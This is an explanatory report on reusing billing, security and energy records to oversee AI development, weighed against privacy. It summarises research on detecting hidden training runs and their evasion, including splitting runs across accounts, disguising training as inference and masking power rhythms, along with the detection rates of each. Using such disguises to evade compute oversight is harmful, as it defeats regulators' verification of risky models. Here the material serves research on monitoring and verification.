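# Reusing billing, security and energy logs for AI safety oversight, and the conflict with privacy

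## How one log comes to serve two purposes

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems automatically record what their machines do so that they can bill customers, keep intruders out of their networks and account for the electricity they use. The same records can show that someone is using an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into other firms' computers, or that a model is itself behaving dangerously. Keeping records to detect, investigate or prove such things is called oversight logging. The question is when a company or a government may use billing, security or energy records for oversight, given that the people and firms in them agreed, at most, to the original use.

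### Records and who holds them

Telemetry is the measurements and event records that a computer system automatically produces about its own operation. A log is a stored, time-stamped series of such records. The essay *OpenAI's Telemetry*, which urges regulators to use this material, gives examples. A log entry may note that a customer hit a limit on requests. A "trace" follows one request through its steps, such as two web searches and the removal of duplicate results. A "metric" is a number that the company tracks, such as response time or cost per request. Software from different makers can produce all of these in a shared format, OpenTelemetry. But its rules for recording calls to AI models, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still have the status "Development".

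A model's own account of its telemetry is no substitute for a log. The essay describes asking an OpenAI model for a profile of the author's usage. The model gave a detailed answer that put the number of active days at 24, but the conversation file exported afterward showed 29, and most of the other figures differed too.

Content is what a user sends to a model and what the model returns, including files and code. Metadata is everything else about the interaction, including the account, the time, the length, the network address and the model used. For a phone call, the itemised bill is metadata and a recording is content. The retention window is how long the holder keeps a record before deleting it. Some business customers have a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request.

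Four parties hold these records. One is the compute provider, which rents out the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for using compute providers' records in AI regulation and lists what these companies already have: customers' names, payment details and network addresses, the hardware each customer rented and for how many hours, and the machines' power draw and internal network traffic. Providers do not normally see the code or data that a customer runs.

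The model developer sees much more of what people do with a model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only developers have the logs of how users interact with their models and the internal reports of safety incidents.

A business customer, a firm that buys access to the model for its staff or products, can keep a detailed record of its own. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, its coding agent records each model request and tool use, counts tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers charge) and costs, and exports all this to a collector that the customer runs. Administrators of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, can also see users' prompts, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*.

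End users hold the least data. ChatGPT users can export their past conversations, but not the statistics that OpenAI derives from them. *OpenAI's Telemetry* describes one such export. It is also hard for users to find out who else has access to their data. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five chatbot providers and found that they say too little about the outside vendors they share data with, even when the sharing is for safety auditing.

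One company can fill two of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing and develops models. A firm may also buy a developer's model through a compute provider's cloud platform, which gives the compute provider much more direct access to records of how the firm uses the model.

### A stolen key at a bank

Suppose a bank gives its programmers a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by sending requests to a model. The bank rents the model directly from its developer, which runs it on a compute provider's machines. Each request carries an access key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to charge. A thief steals the bank's key and uses the model from other computers to attack other firms.

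| Record | What the theft leaves in it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Extra tokens and extra cost under the bank's key | The model developer, and the bank through its invoice. The compute provider bills the developer for machines and sees no separate line for the bank |
| Security | Unfamiliar network addresses, odd hours, refused requests | The model developer for traffic that uses the key; the bank for the computer from which the key leaked |
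| Energy | The power draw of the machines that answered the thief, mixed with that of other customers' requests | The compute provider |
| Content | The thief's prompts, and the code and text that the model returned | The model developer, until its retention window ends. Under zero data retention, only the thief |

The bank's own telemetry does not record the thief's use, because a coding agent sends its records to the collector named in its settings, and the thief's software does not have the bank's settings. So the bank's collector would show an ordinary week while the developer's meter recorded a large bill. Someone who compared the two could infer the theft from metadata alone, but would probably need the content or the victims' logs to learn that the thief was attacking other firms and to identify them.

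METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The usage was visible, but METR missed it for several reasons. Its staff were used to very large tests and spurious error messages, and its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had run into usage limits. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no natural limit on spending. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a contrasting case, a small firm of three developers in Mexico whose usual monthly cost rose about 455-fold in two days, by one developer's account. A billing record reveals theft when the customer's normal use is small and regular and somebody has a reason to look at the bill.

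Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security firm Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. This resembles the bank's case. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another trade, in which resale services buy or steal credentials and sell cheap access to many people at once, many of them developers looking for a bargain. The content log for a stolen key may therefore contain prompts from the thief, the bank's own programmers and buyers who have attacked nobody.

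### Three kinds of reuse

The word "reuse" covers three different changes, with different consequences for the people in the records.

In the first case, the holder of a log uses it for a new purpose. A compute provider's billing records show how much hardware a customer rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider use these figures to work out whether the customer could have trained a very large model. The provider would not collect any new data or share the records with anyone new.

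Giving the same record to a new recipient is a larger step, because the developer no longer controls what happens to the copy. The bank's developer might pass the thief's network addresses to the police or to the firms under attack. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have structured access to developers' telemetry. They concede that this could expose developers to lawsuits, so the law would probably have to protect them.

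Another route is new collection, in which an existing system starts to record something new or keeps its records for longer. In June 2026 Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention of prompts and responses for its most capable models, and withdrew zero data retention wherever customers could use those models. This created a new store of content for customers that had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later restored zero data retention to eligible customers until a new system is ready. That system can keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

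Anthropic openly announced its 30-day rule as a change. But new data collection is often mistaken for a new use of existing logs, partly because the two look alike from outside. An engineer changes a setting, and a system that used to discard prompts now keeps them, with no new device or company involved.

The phrase "already collected" adds to the confusion because it can mean that a company is able to measure something, does measure it, or stores the result. Heim and colleagues mark billing data and power consumption as already collected and customers' code and data as not collected. They place detailed measurements of how hard each chip is working in between, since some compute providers record these and others could do so with existing tools. A law requiring these measurements from every provider would give existing data a new purpose at some companies and require new collection at others.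 *OpenAI's Telemetry* is less precise. It says regulators should stop ignoring what companies measure internally, but its proposal to open that telemetry to auditors would, at a minimum, give the data a new recipient.

Reusing a log is also easier to defend, because a proposal that seems to continue an accepted practice meets less resistance than one that starts a new practice. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), Markus Naarttijärvi describes how Swedish governments defended each extension of preventive surveillance by pointing to the previous one as proof that nothing exceptional was going on.

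Using a log for safety oversight is reuse if the record would have existed anyway, in the same detail and for the same length of time. Otherwise, it is new collection. The count of the bank's tokens would have existed anyway, but a record of the thief's prompts would not, because the contract promised zero data retention. If a developer needs security logs for 30 days but keeps them for 90 in case a safety investigator asks for them, the extra 60 days of retention count as new collection.

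### Purpose limitation, data minimisation and function creep

Under the legal rule of purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. In Europe the rule comes from Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Article 5 treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards, and other new purposes must pass a legal test of compatibility. The rule protects people rather than companies. A log of what each programmer asked, and at what hour, is personal data, while the bank's total bill mostly concerns the bank itself.

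Data minimisation is the rule that personal data must be limited to what the stated purpose needs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, takes this to mean that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should store the data for the minimum time necessary. If a jump in token counts is enough to reveal a stolen key, detecting stolen keys does not justify reading prompts. But a broader purpose permits more data, and "detecting any dangerous use of AI" could require nearly all of it, so how much the rule limits collection depends on how narrowly a company words its safety purpose.

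Function creep is the spread of a data system to uses beyond the one its operators introduced it for and the public accepted. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' entry to company grounds, which an employer then uses to track attendance. The term is a criticism, not a legal rule. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change, one that looks like more of the same but is a change in kind, and so calls for a debate it might otherwise escape.

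### What the two sides want

Advocates of reuse want the records that companies already keep to count as evidence about AI safety, and to be open to regulators, researchers or the companies' own investigators. The compute proposal is more modest. Heim and colleagues limit it to the few corporations that train or run models at the largest scale, because the records about them contain little personal data, and exclude services that sell access to a ready-made model. The bank's case therefore needs a different argument, which Anthropic provides. Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern.

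Many business customers that Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention, partly because they must notify their own customers of every new company that holds their data. OpenAI has begun testing a system that, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), is meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions and send the company only a short, narrow safety alert instead of the content.

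Privacy advocates want companies to hold less data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, asks AI companies to minimise the data police can obtain, insist on a warrant before handing over conversations, fight bulk demands in court, and warn users in advance so that they can object. EFF argues that even when a company acts in good faith, police and private litigants eventually ask for any large store of user data, whatever the reason for creating it, and that people who expect this will stop asking a chatbot how to leave an abusive partner.

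## What billing and operations records show about AI computing

Researchers have developed the case for reusing compute providers' records more fully than the case for reusing any other kind of log. This work starts from a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues, which drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. They left testing on working machines to others. Several groups took up parts of the proposal in 2025 and 2026.

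### Five classes of data

Heim and colleagues sort the data into five classes. In the table, a node is a single data-centre computer, which may hold several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

| Class | Examples | Already collected? | What it helps to verify | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it, yes |
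| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Amount of computing and type of workload | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Amount of computing and type of workload | Partly, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level | How busy each chip and its memory are | By some providers | Amount of computing and type of workload | Partly, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
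| Workload-level | Code, training data, settings | No | All of this, plus details such as which data trained the model | The question does not arise, because the provider normally cannot inspect it |

A provider can be more certain of how much hardware an account used than of who is behind the account. Billing records are hard to falsify because the provider creates them. It assigns the chips and records how long they are used, and a customer who wants 10,000 chips has to request that many. Customer records are weaker because most of the information comes from the customer. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to generate convincing photographs of fake identity documents with AI. For the few customers who rent at the largest scale, the same researchers suggest checks like those banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's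 ultimate owners.

The last column of the table applies to cases where the customer and the provider are different companies. Some leading developers run their own data centres, so the company under scrutiny also keeps the log. Heim and colleagues concede that this weakens verification and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection for such cases.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations, each a single multiplication or addition, a customer's hardware has performed. The formula is:

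operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The peak is the chip's highest theoretical speed, and utilisation is the average share of that speed it achieves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for estimating their own training compute. A compute provider can take the number of chips and the running time from the bill and the peak from the chip's data sheet, so it has to measure or assume only the utilisation.

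Suppose that a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, put the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, and typical utilisation in training language models between 20% and 60%. At 40%, the total is:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

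This figure matters because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), they include restricting a model's access to the market and fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

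The next table shows how the estimate changes with utilisation. The last column gives the amount on each account if the developer divides the work equally among four accounts.

| Utilisation | Whole run | Each of four equal parts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

A rough guess at utilisation is good enough for the undivided run, because utilisation would have to fall below about 13%, well outside the usual range, to bring the total under the threshold. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, and the totals in the 30% and 50% rows are within that margin, at 25% below and above the middle row. For a run closer to the threshold, the provider would need real measurements. Heim and colleagues call this "empirical" accounting, as opposed to "theoretical" accounting from the bill, and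 list possible sources such as counters built into the chips, data traffic and power draw.

Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error than not knowing the utilisation. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. With 8-bit numbers, the same 10,000 chips at the same utilisation could have performed about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the bill would not show which format they used. When the format is unknown or mixed, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the fastest one, which may overstate the total.

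The legal total also differs from any figure on a bill. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computing used to produce private synthetic data (training material written by another model), including samples it later discarded. It may leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments. A bill combines all of these and omits whatever the developer ran elsewhere. The developer's total at one provider is therefore only an upper limit on the computing used for any single training run there.

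Developers can also estimate training computation from the model's size and the amount of training text, but compute providers cannot, because they do not see the model. For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number adjusted during training) for each token of text. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both this estimate and the hardware-based figure, since a large gap between them could reveal a false declaration. A compute provider's records could then provide an independent check on the hardware-based figure. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the legal authority to demand those records.

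### Telling training from other work

A customer with 10,000 chips for 90 days could train one large model or several small ones, run a chatbot, or simulate the climate. Workload classification means trying to tell these uses apart without looking at the code. The two main questions are whether the work is AI and, if so, whether it is training or inference (running a finished model).

The crudest way to identify a likely large training run uses only the hardware order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them is more likely than others to be planning one. Finer methods use cluster-level and node-level data. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training to keep the chips steadily busy, produce regular traffic patterns between nodes and exchange little data with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, receives questions and sends answers over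 the internet all day.

They cite 2022 work by Weiss and colleagues, in which classifiers were 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs, but doubt that this would hold in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

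The most thorough test so far is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including how busy the chip and its memory were, temperature, clock speeds and power draw. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

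Training leaves a physical trace because it takes more computation per token than inference. Training first runs the text forward through the model, as in inference, and then runs backward through the same steps to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much as inference on the same text. A developer can spread this computation out or mix it with other work, but cannot train the model without it.

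Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise over five rounds. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads did badly, and its detection rate in the second round ranged from 0% to 91% depending on the disguise. After training on some disguises, it averaged about 95% accuracy against others it had not seen. It did worst when the evader could study its inner workings, with detection rates for unfamiliar disguises ranging from 43% to 87%. AI training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

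That last result is encouraging for oversight, because any training run near the EU threshold needs thousands of chips. But the largest machines in the experiment had only eight chips, and nobody has published a comparable test on a cluster of 10,000. The method also needs accurate readings. The owner of a data centre controls the underlying system that reports them, and could forge them unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware. A customer who rents chips does not control that system.

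The readings are always available on these chips without slowing them down, but providers may not store them every second. Classification would therefore reuse existing records at some companies and require new collection at others. Although the readings contain no customer code or data, Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some kinds of metadata could still expose details of a customer's data.

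*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) looks for these signs in electrical current. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects the popular idea that training can be recognized by its need for more precise numbers than inference, because developers have already trained large models with low-precision numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that classifiers can separate training from inference now, but warns that this may become harder as the two grow more alike. A classifier would therefore need regular retraining on current workloads.

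### One training run on four accounts

Dividing a large job to keep each part below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. If the developer in the example spreads its run over four accounts, each shows about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. The developer's legal duty does not change, since the AI Act counts all the computing that went into the model. But a provider that looks at each account separately will not notice the run.

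Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find such runs. Fist also worked on the 2024 proposal, and the method builds on it. It rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten compute providers can host the largest training runs.
- These providers can record the hardware, duration, internal traffic and internet traffic of each workload.
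- They can establish who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The method first picks out every workload that could be part of a large training run, using a cut-off much lower than the legal threshold. For the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, the cut-off would be around 10²⁴. The same proportion under the EU rule would give a cut-off of 10²³, and each of the four parts in the example is far above that.

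Next, the method adds up the customer's workloads that follow one another, and those that run side by side and exchange a lot of data. The four parts total 3.1 × 10²⁵, so the customer goes on a list for inspection. The method also checks the rate of computing, to catch a developer that has used little so far but is on course to cross the threshold. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on this rate so low that anyone who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

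The rate limit is the stricter test. Spreading 10²⁵ operations over three years gives about 10¹⁷ per second. If the four parts run at the same time on 2,500 chips each, every part exceeds this rate about tenfold and would attract attention on its own. But at 40% utilisation, about 260 chips are enough to reach the limit, no matter how short the job is. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to miss fewer runs, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training. This makes sense for a threshold near the frontier, but at the EU's lower threshold, the list for inspection would probably include many customers who rent a few hundred chips for ordinary research.

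Seferis and Fist did not run the method on real records. They argue that it would catch the forms of structuring they list if their assumptions hold. For example, a disguise can add activity to a workload but cannot reduce the computing that training needs, so a test of size will still flag it. That seems right, but the test only identifies large workloads. An inspector must then decide which of them are training, and classifiers are meant to help with this. Rahman and Tajdari go further and argue that detecting structuring would become unworkable if customers could reliably disguise training from their hosts.

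The weakest assumption is probably that providers can tell which accounts belong together. The method adds up each customer's workloads, and customer records are the easiest to falsify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the more pessimistic assumption that all of a cloud service's apparently separate customers may be working for one actor. Under that assumption, identity checks are not enough, and a provider would also have to look for data passing between accounts.

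Detecting structuring across several companies also raises a privacy problem, because each provider would have to give customer records to a new recipient, either its competitors or a central body. Heim and colleagues point to commercial secrecy and competition law as obstacles. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, but these would have to match across providers so that each customer's use could be added up. A pattern of use would therefore still belong to one recognisable firm.

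Heim and colleagues were also optimistic because the next generation of models will need roughly ten times as much computing as today's largest. If a threshold is set just above today's largest models, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This deters the largest runs much more than those just over the threshold. The run in the example is about three times the threshold, so splitting it among four accounts is enough to keep each one below it.

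Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails in one case, when a model is trained in nearly independent pieces that exchange almost no data. In the experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, researchers cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, but with only four sites of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave visible traffic in a frontier run. If developers eventually need almost no traffic between the parts, the parts will look like unrelated jobs.

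### What the size of a job leaves out

Suppose two laboratories each rent 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a model on biological data, one to design vaccines and the other to make a virus more dangerous. Their bills, the traffic between nodes and the readings from the chips could all be identical, because the hardware performs the same kinds of multiplication whatever the numbers represent. Heim and colleagues recognise that a provider cannot check which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing code or data. Billing and operations records do not reveal the purpose of the work, so they intrude less on privacy than content does but cannot separate harmful work from harmless work.

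They would not have helped the bank with the stolen key either, because the compute provider would have seen only a model answering questions as usual.

A compute threshold can select the models that deserve a closer look, on the theory that models trained with more computing are more capable and can do more damage. Erben and colleagues consider training compute still the best measure available before a model's release, because regulators can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. But they also found that its link to capability has weakened.

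Training is becoming more efficient. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.0 × 10²⁵ a year from now and 3.5 × 10²⁴ after two years, so developers could reach the same capability below the threshold without trying to evade it. Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, a technique called distillation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the small model's computing total need not include the computing that trained the large one.

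Meanwhile, a growing number of models exceed the fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. However, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. A higher threshold would mean fewer inspections and fewer customers under scrutiny, but it would also miss more of the efficient models, so no single threshold can fix both problems.

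The second reason is that a model can gain ability after training, when its user uses more computing for each answer. The model may reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine the best. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a small open Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters, which matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini with the help of such a technique. Tools and specialised data can add further abilities. None of this appears in the model's training total, and anyone with a copy of an open model can do it on rented chips.

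A compute provider would still have a record of such heavy use, since it bills for chips at the same rate whether they train a model or run one. But the record is hard to interpret because every popular AI service runs inference on a large scale. The amount of inference is therefore an even poorer guide to danger than the size of a training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but need separate rules for models in use. Goemans and colleagues also want to add to the rules for models rather than replace them, and their suggestions include monitoring models after release and overseeing the cloud services that run them.

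## What energy records show about AI computing

A company that trains models in its own data centre keeps its own billing and operations records and could falsify them. Records of its electricity use are harder to falsify, because the power comes from outside and an inspector can clamp a meter around the cable. Energy records therefore appeal to people who want to check on AI developers without trusting them. How much these records reveal depends on the interval between readings, which ranges from a year to a ten-millionth of a second.

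### Who measures what, and how often

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report their energy use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and covers every site whose computing and network equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. By 15 May each year, the operator must report the site's total energy use for the previous calendar year and how much of it went to that equipment, along with figures on water, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. Operators do not have to report what the computers were doing or how many AI chips the site has. The European Commission sees the figures for each site, and member states see those for sites in their territory, but both must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals and averages.

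These rules are changing under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which appeared on 21 September 2026. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), in The Brussels Times, reported that the regulation could enter into force only after two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, and that the first labels for individual sites should follow in 2027. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters, describes public labels that grade each site from A to G on its energy and water efficiency. Under that draft, operators would measure computing energy at each rack (a cabinet of servers), whereas the 2024 regulation normally has them measure it further upstream, at the backup power system. Rack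 meters would give more detail about where energy is used but not when, since operators would still report one annual total.

The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. A developer that does not know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. That estimate cannot serve as an independent check on the developer's compute total, because it is derived from that total.

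Utilities and data centers also record power use for everyday operation. Utilities typically meter large customers at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of the physical systems behind AI, reports that power meters inside a data center may update every 30 seconds. The chips' built-in sensors update even more often.

| Energy record | Interval | What it covers | Who normally holds it |
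|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability report | A year | One site | The operator, the Commission and the member state |
| AI Act documentation | Once per model | One model | The developer, and the AI Office on request |
| Utility meter | 15 minutes to an hour | One grid connection | The utility and the operator |
| Operations meter | About 30 seconds | Racks or power equipment | The operator |
| Chip sensor | A second or less | One chip | The operator |
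| Inspector's site meter (proposed) | Half a second or less | A site or rack | The inspector |
| Inspector's current probe (experimental) | A ten-millionth of a second | One chip | The inspector |

### One number for a year

A 100-megawatt site that runs at full load all year uses:

100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours

The total is the same whether the site trained models all year, answered users' questions all year or switched between the two every month.

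A single training run can also go unnoticed in a site's annual energy total. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips run for 90 days, enough to reach about three times the EU's compute threshold. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run uses about 30 gigawatt-hours. That is 3.5% of the site's annual total, and growing use of a chatbot could easily change the total by as much.

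The annual energy figure does limit how much computing a site could have done. On the same assumptions, 876 gigawatt-hours would be enough for about 29 such runs, so the limit rules out very little at a large site. A 500-kilowatt site, however, could perform only about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than half the EU threshold. The EU's reporting duty therefore covers roughly the sites that could train a model above the threshold on their own, although more efficient chips or 8-bit numbers would let smaller sites do so too.

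### A power trace from one chip

A power trace is a series of readings of power draw over time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded traces from a single Nvidia H200 chip by clamping a probe around its power cables and taking 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary traces covered 17 language models, which they both trained and ran, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

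Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip's memory limits the speed of this step, so power use briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to make training look like inference by splitting the update into small chunks, slowing the chip down, mixing training steps with decoy inference, or mixing inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of parameters. This gave them another 680 traces. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier caught, as a range across models.

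| Disguise | Classifier trained on ordinary traces only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Update in chunks | 100% | 100% |
| Slower chip | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. But all these results come from one chip. Monitoring every chip in a large data centre this way would require thousands of probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

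### The rhythm of a whole site

A single meter on the incoming supply would be far more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out what such a meter would need to record. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Power drops by about 30% during each pause, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

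The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strong each frequency is in each frame. A program then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

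score = (1/N) × [ΣL − Σ|change in frequency|]

Here N is the number of frames, and L is the logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency, compared with the median frequency in that frame. The second sum subtracts one point for every 1/16 of a cycle per second that the chosen frequency moves between neighbouring frames. A strong rhythm that drifts slowly keeps a high score, while random noise does not, because following the noise takes too many jumps. The program reports training when the score exceeds a limit set to give false alarms in 1% of cases.

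In simulations, this method caught at least 96% of undisguised training if the meter took at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and with one every two seconds it was no better than chance. Each reading also had to average over half a second or less. When readings averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32% even with 20 readings a second, because each reading mixed the high and low parts of a cycle. A utility meter with a 15-minute interval combines about 900 cycles into one number, so no analysis can recover the rhythm.

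How often a meter must measure power depends on where it sits and what else it records. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second, but they took it at the chip and also had eight other measurements.

Running other jobs alongside training did not hide it from the simulated site meter. The standard test included eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, and the method still found every run when the main job's share of the power fell to 20%. The only one of eight disguises that worked well was to vary how much text the model processes before each update, so that the training cycles differ in length. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. The disguise did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the uneven updates. In a test on a small model, reaching the same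 result took 93% more computing.

A battery might be a cheaper way to hide the pattern of power use. It could supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge during the pauses, so the meter records a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, and they point out that operators may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. An inspector could place the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which would charge and discharge in time with the computation.

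The method can also produce false positives. It detects a regular cycle, and bulk inference, such as evaluating a model on a large set of questions, may produce a cycle similar to that of training. The method also does not show whether a training run exceeds a legal limit, which matters at a site that is allowed to run small training jobs.

The larger weakness is that all the site-level traces were simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Measurements from whole sites are proprietary. Experiments therefore provide good evidence that training can be detected from a single chip's power use. Detecting it from the power measured at a site's main cable is plausible but untested.

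### What a detailed trace gives away

The owners of those measurements have reasons to keep them private. Unlike a household's electricity meter, which can reveal when people are at home, a data centre's meter mostly reveals information about the firm. Cruzes warns that power profiles reveal training schedules and model sizes, and that fault records reveal weak points in the infrastructure. A competitor with the power trace that an inspector needs could probably see when a developer started a large training run and how often it broke down. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* describes the confidentiality and commercial sensitivity of the reported figures, which are only annual totals, as a notable difficulty with the EU rules.

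Very fine measurements can expose even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and even users' text. A power trace that detailed can't safely be treated as metadata, because it may reveal content.

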